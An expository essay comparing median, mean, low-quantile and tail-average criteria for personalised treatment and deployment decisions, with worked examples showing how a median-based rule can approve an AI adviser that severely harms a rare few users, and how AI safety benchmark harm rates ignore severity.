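# Median and mean criteria for personalised decisions, and rare severe harm from AI systems

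## The decision problem and the ways to summarise its outcomes

A personalised decision rule chooses an action for each kind of person, such as a drug for patients with a certain blood count, a training course for unemployed people of a certain age, or an AI adviser for some users and none for others. Statisticians call such a rule a policy, a treatment regime or a treatment rule, and study how to learn a good one from data. To compare policies they need a criterion, a number that summarises people's outcomes, and they usually use the average. *Median Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Liu and Kennedy, 2021) proposes using the median among people who share the same observed characteristics instead, because a few extreme results can change an average greatly but barely affect a median. That robustness may be a danger when an AI system's worst effects fall on very few users. Could a median criterion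 approve a system that severely harms some of them, and would an average, or a measure of the worst outcomes, do better?

A small example shows the conflict. A company can offer an AI adviser to a group of 1,000 similar users. Without the adviser, everyone's outcome is 0. With it, 999 users gain 1 each and one user loses $L$. Let $L$ be 2,000. Rank the users from worst to best, and the one in the middle has +1, so the median is +1. The mean is

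$$\frac{999 \times 1 - 2{,}000}{1{,}000} = -1.001 .$$

Two people who agree on every fact about the 1,000 users can still decide differently: one who goes by the median deploys the adviser, since +1 is better than 0, while one who goes by the mean withholds it. The mean becomes negative once the loss $L$ exceeds 999, but the median stays at +1 however large $L$ is.

Calculating the mean also requires somebody to put gains and losses on a common scale and judge that this one loss is as bad as 2,000 ordinary gains are good. To find the median of a single group, we only need to know who fared better than whom.

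### Outcomes, subgroups and policies

An outcome, $Y$, is a number for how well things went for one person, with larger values better. Covariates, $X$, are the characteristics of a person that the decision-maker observes before deciding, and a subgroup is everyone with the same covariates, $X = x$. The action $A$ is 1 for the adviser and 0 for no adviser. Each person has one potential outcome per action: $Y^1$ is what would happen to them with the adviser, $Y^0$ what would happen without it. A policy $d$ assigns an action $d(x)$ to each subgroup, so a person's outcome under the policy is

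$$Y^d = d(X)\,Y^1 + (1-d(X))\,Y^0 .$$

The 1,000 users form a single subgroup because their covariates do not distinguish them from one another. If the company could tell beforehand which user would lose 2,000, that user would belong to a different subgroup, and either criterion would withhold the adviser from that subgroup. Rare severe harm is a very bad outcome for a small share of a subgroup, so the company cannot predict from the covariates alone who will suffer it.

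The conditional mean, $\mu_a(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y^a \mid X = x]$, is the average outcome in a subgroup when everyone in it receives action $a$. The conditional median,

$$m_a(x) = \inf\{v : \mathbb{P}(Y^a \le v \mid X = x) \ge 1/2\},$$

is the smallest value that at least half of the subgroup falls at or below. In the example $\mu_1 = -1.001$ and $m_1 = 1$, while $\mu_0$ and $m_0$ are both 0. The mean-optimal policy chooses action 1 wherever $\mu_1(x) > \mu_0(x)$. The policy that Liu and Kennedy propose chooses it wherever $m_1(x) > m_0(x)$.

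Grading a policy over a whole population means combining subgroups. With means the order of operations is irrelevant, since the average of the subgroup averages, weighted by size, is the overall average: $\mathbb{E}[Y^d] = \mathbb{E}_X[\mu_{d(X)}(X)]$. This is the figure by which researchers typically judge a treatment rule, according to *Adaptive Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Mean Potential Outcome* (2026). With medians the order matters. Pool everyone first, and the result is the marginal median,

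$$m(Y^d) = \inf\{v : \mathbb{P}(Y^d \le v) \ge 1/2\},$$

the outcome that half of the whole population falls at or below. Take each subgroup's median first and average afterwards, and the result is the average conditional median effect, or ACME:

$$\mathrm{ACME}(d) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[m(Y^d \mid X)\big] = \mathbb{E}_X\big[m_{d(X)}(X)\big].$$

Suppose there are three subgroups of equal size, and everyone in the first has outcome 0, everyone in the second has outcome 1 and everyone in the third has outcome 8. The marginal median is 1 and the ACME is 3. The ACME is a level rather than a comparison between two actions, and Liu and Kennedy acknowledge that they use the word "effect" in its name loosely.

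A policy that can treat each subgroup differently maximises the population mean by choosing the action with the higher conditional mean in each subgroup separately. It maximises the ACME in the same way, by choosing the action with the higher conditional median. A single subgroup is therefore enough to compare the two criteria. It would not be enough for the marginal median, because the best action for one subgroup can then depend on outcomes in another.

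Two further summaries describe the lower end of the distribution. The quantile at level $\tau$,

$$Q_\tau(Y^a \mid X = x) = \inf\{v : \mathbb{P}(Y^a \le v \mid X = x) \ge \tau\},$$

is the outcome that a share $\tau$ of the subgroup falls at or below. The median is the case $\tau = 0.5$. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y^a \mid X = x) = \frac{\int_0^\alpha Q_\tau(Y^a \mid X = x)\,d\tau}{\alpha} ,$$

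the average outcome among the worst-off share $\alpha$, for instance the worst 5%. A quantile marks one position in the ranking, and CVaR averages over all the positions up to it. Qi, Pang and Liu (2019), in *Estimating Individualized Decision Rules with Tail Controls*, built a criterion for personalised decisions on CVaR so as to guard against adverse events.

All of these subgroup summaries are functions of the distribution of outcomes in a subgroup under a given action, $F_a(y \mid x) = \mathbb{P}(Y^a \le y \mid X = x)$. *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (Fang, Chen and Liu, 2026) estimates this distribution once and then computes from it whichever criterion the decision-maker prefers. The choice of criterion is thus separate from the estimation, so better data alone would not settle the disagreement over the adviser.

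### Only one outcome per person

The example gives both potential outcomes for every user, which real data never do. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) use the case of Zeus, a patient who dies five days after a heart transplant. The transplant caused his death if he would have lived without it, but nobody can know whether he would have. Similarly, when a user follows an AI adviser and then loses money, the records contain $Y^1$ for that user, but $Y^0$ can never be observed.

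Under three assumptions, the outcomes of other people can stand in for the missing ones.

- **Consistency**, $Y = AY^1 + (1-A)Y^0$: the outcome on record is the person's potential outcome under the action they actually received. The usual reading also excludes interference, where one person's outcome depends on what others receive. An adviser that gave a thousand people the same stock tip, and so moved the price, would break this condition.
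- **Positivity**, $\mathbb{P}(\varepsilon \le \mathbb{P}(A=1 \mid X) \le 1-\varepsilon) = 1$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$: in every subgroup a person has a real chance of receiving either action. Probabilities merely above 0 and below 1 can be enough to identify an average effect, as the University of Oxford's *Causal assumptions* explains, but the margin $\varepsilon$ is often necessary to keep the variance of estimates under control.
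- **Exchangeability**, $A \perp Y^a \mid X$, also known as unconfoundedness: within a subgroup, who receives the adviser is unrelated to how they would fare with it or without it. If people in financial trouble seek the adviser out, and the covariates do not record the trouble, the assumption fails. Random assignment secures it by design.

The argument from the assumptions to the data takes two steps:

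$$\mathbb{P}(Y^a \le y \mid X=x) = \mathbb{P}(Y^a \le y \mid X=x, A=a) = \mathbb{P}(Y \le y \mid X=x, A=a).$$

Exchangeability gives the first equality and consistency the second. Positivity ensures that the subgroup contains people with $A = a$. The right-hand side contains only recorded quantities, so with enough data we can learn the whole distribution under each action, including the conditional mean, the conditional median, every quantile and the CVaR. Adding covariates may make exchangeability more believable, but it also makes positivity harder to satisfy, as *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) points out.

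Even then, the data usually cannot identify the treatment harm rate, $\mathbb{P}(Y^1 < Y^0)$, which is the share of people who do worse under an action than they would have done without it. This rate depends on both potential outcomes of the same person. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of an online experiment in which half of the users shown the old version of a page click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users click and stopped the other half from clicking. The data look identical in both cases, and a larger experiment would not help. Kallus proves that, for outcomes with two values, data identify the share harmed only in degenerate cases, where at least one of the two actions leads to the same outcome for everyone with the same covariates.

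The running example has that degenerate form by construction. Everyone would be at 0 without the adviser, so the adviser harmed the user who ends at −2,000. In practice, people's outcomes vary even without an AI system, so a bad outcome after using one is not by itself evidence that the system did harm. CVaR describes the worst-off 5% of users, but they may not be the people the system hurt, and CVaR does not identify those people.

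### How an AI evaluation score is built

Before a launch, testers seldom have data on users' outcomes, so they rely on test cases. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators choose a set of test items, such as questions or tasks, decide how to present them to the model, and run each item several times because the model's answers vary. Then they grade the responses. If no program can check an answer, a second language model grades it using a rubric, a written scale with explicit criteria for each level. Evaluators should compare this model's grades with human grades on a representative sample. Finally, they combine the grades across the repeated runs of each item, then across items. The guidance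 recommends choosing how to combine grades according to the purpose of the evaluation, for example using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment.

Averages are the common choice. Evaluators often report one accuracy figure, the proportion of correct outputs, according to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards agency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe mean success rates as the dominant way to evaluate AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. In safety tests the counterpart is the harm rate. The judge gives response $i$ the mark $h_i = 1$ if it is harmful and $h_i = 0$ if it is not, and over $n$ responses

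$$\text{harm rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i .$$

The harm rate is a mean of zeros and ones, so each harmful response adds $1/n$, whatever its consequences. If two agents each do harm in three test cases out of 1,000, both have a harm rate of 0.003, even if one issued three slightly wrong refunds and the other deleted three databases. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly objects that accuracy scores treat all failures as equivalent.

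Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, or standard test sets, in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) rely solely or primarily on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels.

Evaluators can put severity back by weighting the cases. Rabanser and colleagues give a violation of an agent's constraints a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and compute

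$$\text{safety score} = 1 - \mathbb{P}(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}].$$

Unlike a plain harm rate, the formula separates how often an agent does harm from how bad the harm is. But the gravest act has only four times the weight of a minor one, a far narrower range than the adviser example needs.

A test score is also not an outcome in the earlier sense. Its unit is a response rather than a person, and the usual harm rate makes no comparison with what would have happened to the user without the model. Yu and colleagues caution that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm.

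### Leaving out, outweighing and rejecting

A rare harm may have no effect on a criterion's value. In the running example, the conditional median is +1 with a loss of 2,000 and would still be +1 with a loss of two million. A harm rate counts the harmful case but does not measure its severity.

The summary number may also include the harm in full, as a mean does, but gains to other people may outweigh it. With $L = 500$ the adviser's mean outcome is 0.499, so a decision-maker who goes by the mean deploys it. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives an example with much more common harm, in which an intervention benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The average gain is positive, so a rule that maximises average welfare treats the whole group. A defender of the mean can reply that the trade is made openly,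 since anyone who thinks the harm deserves more weight can argue for a larger $L$.

The remaining possibility is to reject a system because of the harm, whatever it does for everyone else. Jin and Egami require a policy to satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}(Y^{d} < Y^0) \le \alpha ,$$

a cap on the treatment harm rate that no amount of benefit can lift. The cap still tolerates some harm. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 10,000 new people, it allows an expected 100 of them to end up worse off. Rabanser and colleagues take a similar line with AI agents. They keep safety out of their overall reliability average and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint. Their reason is easy to check against their own formula: an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and commits a violation of the highest severity in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99, which would look excellent in an average.

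A limit can lead to rejection only if the harm affects the number it applies to. Jin and Egami's cap applies to outcomes with only two values, so it restricts how many people fare worse but not how much worse they fare. A limit on a median is even weaker against rare harm. A company with an absolute rule against launching any product whose conditional median falls below 0 would still launch the adviser at any value of $L$.

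## What a conditional median sees and what it ignores

Liu and Kennedy's rule chooses the action with the higher conditional median in each subgroup. In *Robust regression for optimal individualized treatment rules*, Xiao, Zhang and Lu (2016) had already defined a rule of the same form for any quantile. They measured its value by averaging the subgroup quantiles, which gives the ACME at the 50% quantile. Liu and Kennedy add new estimators, a bound on how precise any estimator can be, and an argument that the median is the right quantity to maximise.

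Liu and Kennedy give two reasons for using the conditional median. The first is robustness, meaning that a few people with extreme outcomes cannot swing the decision for their subgroup. The second is that the decision for one subgroup does not depend on how other subgroups fare, which they call fairness, while admitting that they use the word loosely. The ordinary mean rule is just as independent of other subgroups, so fairness is a reason to prefer the conditional median to the marginal median but not to the mean. Of the two reasons, only robustness favours it over the mean.

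### The job-training example

Liu and Kennedy imagine a population in which half the people have a college degree. The action is a job-training programme and the outcome is the improvement in a person's income. Training does not change graduates' outcomes, which follow a normal distribution with mean 9 and variance 1, written $N(9,1)$. Non-graduates' outcomes follow $N(0,1)$ without training. With training, 80% of them have outcomes from $N(-5,1)$ and 20% from $N(22,1)$.

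The mean for trained non-graduates is $0.8 \times (-5) + 0.2 \times 22 = +0.4$. For the median $m$, the successful fifth are so far up the scale that only the other four fifths can lie below it. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, we need

$$0.8\,\Phi(m+5) = 0.5,$$

which gives $m \approx -4.7$. Without training both figures are 0. The mean rule therefore trains the non-graduates and the median rule does not.

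The mean rule leaves about four in five of them worse off. Data usually cannot identify a treatment harm rate, but here the distributions with and without training barely overlap, so the rate must lie between 78.9% and 80%, however trained people are matched with untrained ones. Nobody has arranged for the winners to compensate the losers, although a defender of the mean can say that the winners gain enough to do so. Most people offered this programme would be right to turn it down.

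### Why not pool everyone first?

*Quantile-Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) studies policies that maximise a quantile of the whole population's outcomes. The 50% quantile is the marginal median, which also resists outliers. In the training example, though, maximising the marginal median means choosing the programme.

Without training, half the population is near 9 and half near 0, and the marginal median falls in the gap between them, at 4.5. Training lifts a fifth of the non-graduates, a tenth of the population, from below the gap to far above it. The median person is now a graduate, and the marginal median rises to about 8.2. The other non-graduates drop from around 0 to around −5, but this doesn't affect the marginal median because they were already in the lower half of the population.

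Liu and Kennedy's second case changes only the graduates' outcomes, which now follow $N(-4,2)$ with or without training. The marginal median is now about −1.7 if the non-graduates go untrained and about −4.3 if they train, so the best policy for non-graduates by this criterion has reversed because graduates became poorer. The non-graduates' conditional mean and conditional median are the same in both cases, so neither the mean rule nor Liu and Kennedy's rule changes its recommendation.

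Their Proposition 2 shows that this is not a quirk of the numbers. For two equally large subgroups $A$ and $B$ with normal outcomes, the marginal median is

$$\frac{\sigma_B\,\mu_A + \sigma_A\,\mu_B}{\sigma_A + \sigma_B},$$

so each subgroup's mean $\mu$ has the *other* subgroup's standard deviation $\sigma$ as its weight. Suppose an action raises both the mean and the standard deviation in subgroup $B$, and raises the standard deviation by the larger factor. The proposition states that some outcome distributions in subgroup $A$ then make the action optimal for $B$, and others make it wrong for $B$. For example, let the action raise $B$'s mean from 1.5 to 2 and its standard deviation from 1 to 4, and let $A$ have a standard deviation of 1 throughout. If $A$'s mean is 10, treating $B$ takes the marginal median from 5.75 to 8.4. If $A$'s mean is 0, it takes the marginal median from 0.75 down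 to 0.4.

This matters when the mix of people changes. A company might choose a policy using test users and then launch it to a different public. Liu and Kennedy point out that a policy chosen by the marginal median can stop being optimal after such a shift, even if every kind of user responds just as in the test. The conditional rules do not have this problem, and there seems to be no serious objection to their view that someone who wants a median should take it within subgroups.

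### The same example with the signs reversed

Suppose training gives 80% of non-graduates an outcome from $N(5,1)$ and 20% an outcome from $N(-22,1)$. The mean is $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times (-22) = -0.4$ and the median is about +4.7. The mean rule therefore withholds the training, while the median rule provides it and one non-graduate in five loses about 22. This reversal is this reference's own calculation; Liu and Kennedy do not discuss it.

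Liu and Kennedy object to the mean rule because it can benefit a small part of a group at the majority's expense, but the median rule can benefit the majority at the expense of a small part. Reversing the sign of every outcome also reverses the sign of the mean and the median, so any example in which a rare windfall sways the mean but not the median can be turned into one in which a rare disaster does the same. Someone might reasonably want to disregard windfalls and still count disasters. The median can't do this because it is equally robust to extreme outcomes in both directions.

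This makes their closing advice hard to accept as a general rule. They suggest that the mean is most useful when it is close to the median, and that the median is preferable otherwise. In the reversed example, the mean and median differ by more than 5 because a fifth of the people suffer badly.

A higher median also does not always mean that most people gain. Suppose three people would have outcomes of 0, 10 and 20 without an action, and 30, 9 and 15 respectively with it. The median rises from 10 to 15, but two of the three are worse off, and the median of the individual changes is −1. *Limits of Approximating the Median Treatment Effect* argues that researchers usually estimate the difference between two medians because they cannot estimate the quantity they want, the median of the individual differences.

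### How far a small share can move the median

A fifth is not rare. To see what happens with smaller shares, suppose an action harms a share $q < 1/2$ of a subgroup so badly that they all end up below everyone else. Let $G$ be the distribution of outcomes among the unharmed. For any value $v$ within the range of the unharmed, the share of the whole subgroup at or below $v$ is

$$F(v) = q + (1-q)\,G(v).$$

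The median is the value at which this share reaches one half. Setting $F(m) = 1/2$ and rearranging gives

$$G(m) = \frac{1/2 - q}{1-q},$$

so the new median is the $(1/2-q)/(1-q)$ quantile of the unharmed. The size of the loss does not appear in the formula. With $q = 0.2$ the level is 0.375, which reproduces the +4.7 of the reversed example.

If the outcomes of the unharmed are normal, the median falls below their own median by the following amounts.

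| Share harmed | Quantile of the unharmed that becomes the median | Fall, in standard deviations of the unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 0.013 |
| 5% | 47.4% | 0.066 |
| 10% | 44.4% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 0.32 |
| 40% | 16.7% | 0.97 |
| 49% | 2.0% | 2.06 |

On an exam with a standard deviation of 100 points, harm to 1% of pupils lowers the median by 1.3 points, whether those pupils lose 500 points or leave school for good. A tutoring program that ruined 1% of its pupils, chosen at random, and raised everyone else's score by 2 points would still produce a higher median score than no program.

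These falls are upper limits, because the median falls by less if some of the harmed still finish above some of the unharmed. The table compares the new median with that of the unharmed, which is the right comparison if harm occurs at random. If harm instead affects only people who would have been at the bottom anyway, nobody crosses the middle of the ranking, and the median does not fall by even 0.013 standard deviations. A product can therefore harm its most vulnerable users without changing the median.

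### Ties and majority votes

When many people share the same outcome, the median can also stay the same under random harm. In the running example, every unharmed user has an outcome of +1, so every quantile of $G$ is 1 and the adviser's median stays at 1 until half of the users are harmed.

When there are only two possible outcomes, the median is the more common one. If survival is coded as 1 and death as 0, the median is 1 when more than half of a subgroup survive, and 0 otherwise. An action that raises survival from 49% to 51% therefore raises the median from 0 to 1, but an action that raises survival from 51% to 99%, or cuts it from 99% to 51%, leaves the median at 1. Liu and Kennedy assume continuous outcomes, so their theory does not cover binary ones, but the marks in AI safety tests are usually binary. If a judge marks each response harmful or harmless, the median response is harmless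 as long as fewer than half are harmful.

Some papers propose ways to break ties. *A sequential classification learning for estimating quantile optimal treatment regimes* (Xia, Zhang and Kong, 2025) observes that when outcomes are discrete, many policies typically share the highest quantile, and it chooses the one with the highest mean among them. *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 1986) suggests comparing a second quantile when the first is equal, then a third, and so on. This was meant to repair a defect of all quantile criteria. A person who compares a single quantile may be indifferent between two options even when one is better at some points of the distribution and worse at none.

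Suppose an adviser harms one user in 1,000 and doesn't affect the rest. The median outcome is then 0 whether the company releases the adviser or withholds it. If the company breaks the tie by the mean, or by a sufficiently low quantile, it withholds the adviser. But if the other 999 users each gain a penny, releasing the adviser has the higher median, so the company never uses the tie-breaker.

### When the mean and the median must agree

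The mean rule and the median rule make the same choice in a subgroup whenever the two effects, $\mu_1(x)-\mu_0(x)$ and $m_1(x)-m_0(x)$, have the same sign. Liu and Kennedy's Proposition 1 gives a condition that guarantees this. Write $\sigma_a(x)$ for the standard deviation of outcomes in the subgroup under action $a$. The rules agree if

$$|\mu_1(x)-\mu_0(x)| > \sigma_1(x)+\sigma_0(x) \quad\text{and}\quad |m_1(x)-m_0(x)| > \sigma_1(x)+\sigma_0(x).$$

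The proof uses the fact that the mean and median of any distribution differ by at most one standard deviation. If $\mu_1 > \mu_0$, then

$$m_1 \;\ge\; \mu_1 - \sigma_1 \;>\; \mu_0 + \sigma_0 \;\ge\; m_0,$$

where the condition on the means supplies the middle inequality. The same steps work with the roles of the actions, or of mean and median, exchanged. (Either of the two conditions would in fact be enough without the other.)

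A company can't rely on this condition to justify using the median when rare severe harm is the concern, because the harm inflates the standard deviation. In the running example, $\sigma_0 = 0$ and $\sigma_1 \approx 0.0316\,(L+1)$. With $L = 2{,}000$, $\sigma_1$ is about 63, while the means differ by 1.001 and the medians by 1. The condition holds only while $L$ is below about 30. From there up to 999 the rules still agree, though the proposition no longer guarantees it, and above 999 they disagree.

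A larger loss drives the means further apart but does not restore the guarantee, because the standard deviation also grows. If a share $q$ loses a very large amount $L$, the difference between the means grows like $qL$ and the standard deviation like $\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,L$, which is about 32 times as fast for $q = 0.001$.

Xiao and colleagues instead assume that, within a subgroup, the action shifts everyone's outcomes by the same amount and leaves the spread and shape of the distribution unchanged. The mean rule and every quantile rule then coincide. In the running example, the adviser makes outcomes slightly better for 999 people and much worse for one. This changes the shape of the distribution, so this assumption fails too.

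### What better covariates change

The median rule works on subgroups, so a company could try to divide its users more finely. Suppose the running example is scaled up to 20,000 users, 20 of whom lose 2,000, and the company discovers a warning sign in their account histories.

Let the sign flag 30 users, or 0.15%, including all 20 victims. The flagged users now form a subgroup of their own, in which two thirds come to harm, and its median is −2,000. Giving the adviser to everyone has

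$$\mathrm{ACME} = 0.9985 \times 1 + 0.0015 \times (-2{,}000) \approx -2.0,$$

where it was +1 before. The median rule withholds the adviser from the 30 and gives it to the other 19,970, who all gain. Ten flagged users forgo a gain of 1, and nobody loses anything.

Suppose instead that the sign is less precise and flags 200 users, or 1%, again including all 20 victims. A flagged user has a one-in-ten chance of losing 2,000, which is a hundred times the average user's chance. But nine in ten flagged users gain, so their median is +1. The ACME is also +1, and the median rule gives the adviser to everyone. The mean among flagged users is −199.1, so the mean rule withholds the adviser from them.

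The median rule therefore protects people only when their covariates show that they are more likely than not to be harmed. Much real harm cannot be predicted from covariates recorded beforehand, because the company may not know users' circumstances or because the harm may depend on chance, such as which of several possible answers a language model happens to produce.

The ACME of giving the adviser to everyone went from +1 to about −2 when the company added one column to its data, although the policy, the users and their outcomes had not changed. The mean stayed at −1.001 because regrouping people never changes it. Quantiles lack this property, as Manski and Mullahy (2025) note in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, a study of quantile criteria for health policy. Suppose the company cannot act on the sharp warning sign, perhaps because it learns of it only after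 launch, and must offer the adviser to everyone or to no one. Under the ACME criterion, it should withhold the adviser if the ACME is computed with the sign, but deploy it if the ACME is computed without the sign. Liu and Kennedy leave the general problem, where a policy may use only some of the covariates, to future work. Until that problem is solved, a company that reports an ACME ought to report which covariates it used.

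### Bad records and disputed scales

Medians have some considerable advantages, which could outweigh the blind spot. The most familiar is that they are less sensitive to bad data. Suppose that all 1,000 users of the adviser gained 1, but one outcome was mistyped as −2,000. The recorded mean is −1.001, so the mean rule withholds a product that helped everyone, while the median rule correctly deploys it. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) mentions this sensitivity of mean-based estimates to large errors as one reason quantiles are appealing in practice.

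A database containing a false −2,000 is identical to one in which a user really lost 2,000. Liu and Kennedy group "skew or contamination" together when they introduce the weakness of means, but the two call for different responses. Contamination adds numbers that describe nobody's life, while skew can mean that some people's lives went very badly. No summary statistic can show which of these produced the −2,000, so somebody has to check the record. If the record is false, correcting it also corrects the mean.

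Medians also resist manipulation. Rostek describes a planner who polls citizens on how dense a road network they want, from 0 to 1. If the planner builds the average of the answers, people exaggerate. With ten citizens whose preferences are spread evenly over the scale, anyone who wants more than 0.55 does best to answer 1, and anyone who wants less than 0.45 does best to answer 0. If the planner builds the median, nobody gains by lying. The same could hold for outcomes that users report themselves, where a few angry customers or planted reviews might otherwise decide the result.

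A median requires only that outcomes can be ranked. Xia and colleagues give the example of cancer stages 1 to 4, which a doctor can rank but not sensibly average. Manski proves that a person who maximises a quantile, such as the median, makes the same choices under any rescaling that preserves the order of outcomes. Manski and Mullahy see a use for this in health economics, where surveys ask people how bad various states of health would be. Some respondents rate a state as worse than death, and it is hard to say how much worse. A regulator may not want a few very negative answers to determine which treatments a health service funds. The 2,000 in the running example raises the same problem, because whoever sets it can determine which option has the better mean.

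But this advantage and the blind spot are one and the same property. If every order-preserving rescaling leaves the decision unchanged, then so does the rescaling that turns a loss of 2,000 into a loss of 0.01. A criterion that needs no judgement of severity cannot respond to severity. (The ACME does not fully escape such judgements anyway. Averaging the medians of different subgroups requires a common scale, and only the choice within each subgroup depends on ranks alone.)

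### Tiny chances of huge payoffs

Philosophers and decision theorists have a more ambitious argument for medians. An average can depend heavily on outcomes so improbable that no sensible person would plan around them. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a small sum and promises an astronomically large reward. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, they can name a reward large enough that paying has the higher expected value. Stuart Armstrong (2015) points out in *Median utility rather than mean?* that somebody who maximises the median declines. The median also exists for distributions that have no mean.

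Armstrong also gives the obvious counterexample. Suppose seatbelts are a slight nuisance and a person's lifetime risk of dying from not wearing one is below one half. Never wearing a seatbelt then has the best median outcome. Armstrong calls this ridiculous, and replies that it comes from judging seatbelts in isolation. Life contains many other small risks, such as crossing the road without looking or walking along the edges of tall buildings. Someone who chooses a single policy for all of them by its median outcome must take most of the precautions to keep the total risk of death below one half. As independent choices of similar size accumulate, the median of their total tends towards the mean. Even so, by Armstrong's own account, this person accepts a risk of death just under 50%. Counting injuries as well as deaths makes the person more careful.

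One commenter on the essay objected that a robust statistic is insensitive to outliers, which may make it a bad choice when the outliers are what matters. Another argued that the mugging needs no new criterion, because a larger promise is less believable and its probability may shrink as fast as the reward grows.

Whether the argument from accumulation helps with the adviser depends on where one takes the median. Suppose each user independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 2,000 and otherwise gains 1, and the company looks at the median of the total across all its users. With 692 users or fewer, the probability that nobody is harmed is above one half, so the median total is positive. At 693 users, the chance of at least one victim passes one half, and the median total drops to −1,308. With 1,000 users it is −1,001, which is also the expected total. A company that judged a launch of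 this size by the median total would withhold the adviser. Liu and Kennedy's rule takes the median of individual outcomes within the subgroup, before anything has accumulated, so it stays at +1 however many users there are.

### Choosing by a quantile

Manski's published article (1988) put this way of choosing in a general form, proposing that a person might rank risky options by a fixed quantile of utility (a number for how good each result is). A lower quantile means more caution. The article presented this as one reasonable way to choose, alongside maximising average utility. The working paper expressly denies that the quantile model is superior to expected utility.

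Rostek later worked out which patterns of choice identify someone who maximises a quantile. The central one is that the person judges each option by a typical scenario, its "pivotal event". Every other result counts only as better or worse than the typical one, so changing it makes no difference unless it crosses that line. A person who maximises the median is therefore indifferent between a 30% chance of a prize, a 20% chance and no chance at all. Rostek advises against quantile maximisation where the spread of outcomes is a concern.

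Manski and Mullahy extend the model from one person facing many possible futures to a planner responsible for many people. The mathematics hardly changes, but the quantile now expresses aversion to inequality. The lower the quantile, the more the planner attends to the badly off, and at the limit only the worst-off person matters. They note that social choice theorists call such a criterion a "positional dictatorship", because the decision depends on a single position in the ranking. The theory gives no reason to prefer the middle position. Manski and Mullahy decline to single out the median and say that a planner must decide which quantile matters. Liu and Kennedy mention other conditional quantiles only as a possible extension, so using the 50% quantile rather than the 5% quantile still needs to be justified.

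A simple gamble shows how much depends on that number. Suppose someone is offered a small prize for one round of Russian roulette, with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. The player survives and wins the prize five times in six, so the median result is better than that of refusing, and a person who maximises the median accepts, even if the prize is a penny. The same person accepts a package of three pulls, with the cylinder spun before each, because the chance of surviving all three is $(5/6)^3 \approx 58\%$. With four pulls the chance falls to 48%, and the person refuses. But if the pulls are offered one at a time and the player judges each separately, the player accepts every offer, however many came before.

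It is sometimes reasonable to disregard a small chance of disaster. Rostek remarks that somebody who looked only at the worst possible result would not drive. The defence of medians against Pascal's mugger relies on disregarding extremely small chances, but the median also disregards every other chance below one half. A person who maximised the 10% quantile would refuse the revolver at the first pull, but would accept a one-in-1,000 chance of death for the same penny.

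## How the mean, low quantiles, tail averages and harm-rate limits treat the same rare harm

Other criteria may handle rare harm better than the median does. The table shows the value each criterion gives to deploying the adviser in the running example, where one user in 1,000 loses $L$ and the other 999 gain 1. Withholding the adviser has value 0 under every criterion.

| Criterion | $L = 10$ | $L = 500$ | $L = 2{,}000$ | A company using it withholds the adviser if |
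|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | +1 | +1 | +1 | (never) |
| 5% quantile | +1 | +1 | +1 | (never) |
| 0.1% quantile | −10 | −500 | −2,000 | $L > 0$ |
| Mean | 0.989 | 0.499 | −1.001 | $L > 999$ |
| 50% CVaR | 0.978 | −0.002 | −3.002 | $L > 499$ |
| 5% CVaR | 0.78 | −9.02 | −39.02 | $L > 49$ |
| 1% CVaR | −0.1 | −49.1 | −199.1 | $L > 9$ |
| Treatment harm rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | the limit is below 0.1% |

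### What gains can pay for under the mean

If a share $q$ of users lose $L$ and the rest gain $g$ each, the mean is $(1-q)g - qL$, which is negative once

$$L > \frac{(1-q)\,g}{q}.$$

With $q = 0.001$ and $g = 1$, this gives the 999 in the table. A company whose adviser fails the test at $L = 2{,}000$ can pass it by making the harm rarer (one user in 2,002 is enough) or less severe. It can also pass without changing the harm, by raising everyone else's gain from 1 to slightly more than 2. This doesn't help the victim, and many people would deny that it makes the launch more acceptable.

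The best defence of the mean is to judge the decision before anyone knows who will be harmed. At $L = 500$ each user's expected gain is 0.499, so a user who goes by expected value would choose the adviser. This argument is strong when the harm strikes at random and users know the odds, but much weaker if some users were always more likely to be hurt for reasons the covariates do not record. It also assumes that 500 already reflects how bad the loss would be for the person who suffers it.

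### Low quantiles

The 5% quantile among 1,000 users is the outcome of the 50th-worst user. Harm to 49 or fewer users does not change it, however much they lose. Harm to a 50th user lowers it from +1 to $-L$. A harm rarer than a quantile's level does not affect that quantile, so a company that moves from the median to the 5% quantile starts to account for harm to between 5% and 50% of users but still ignores harm to 1%.

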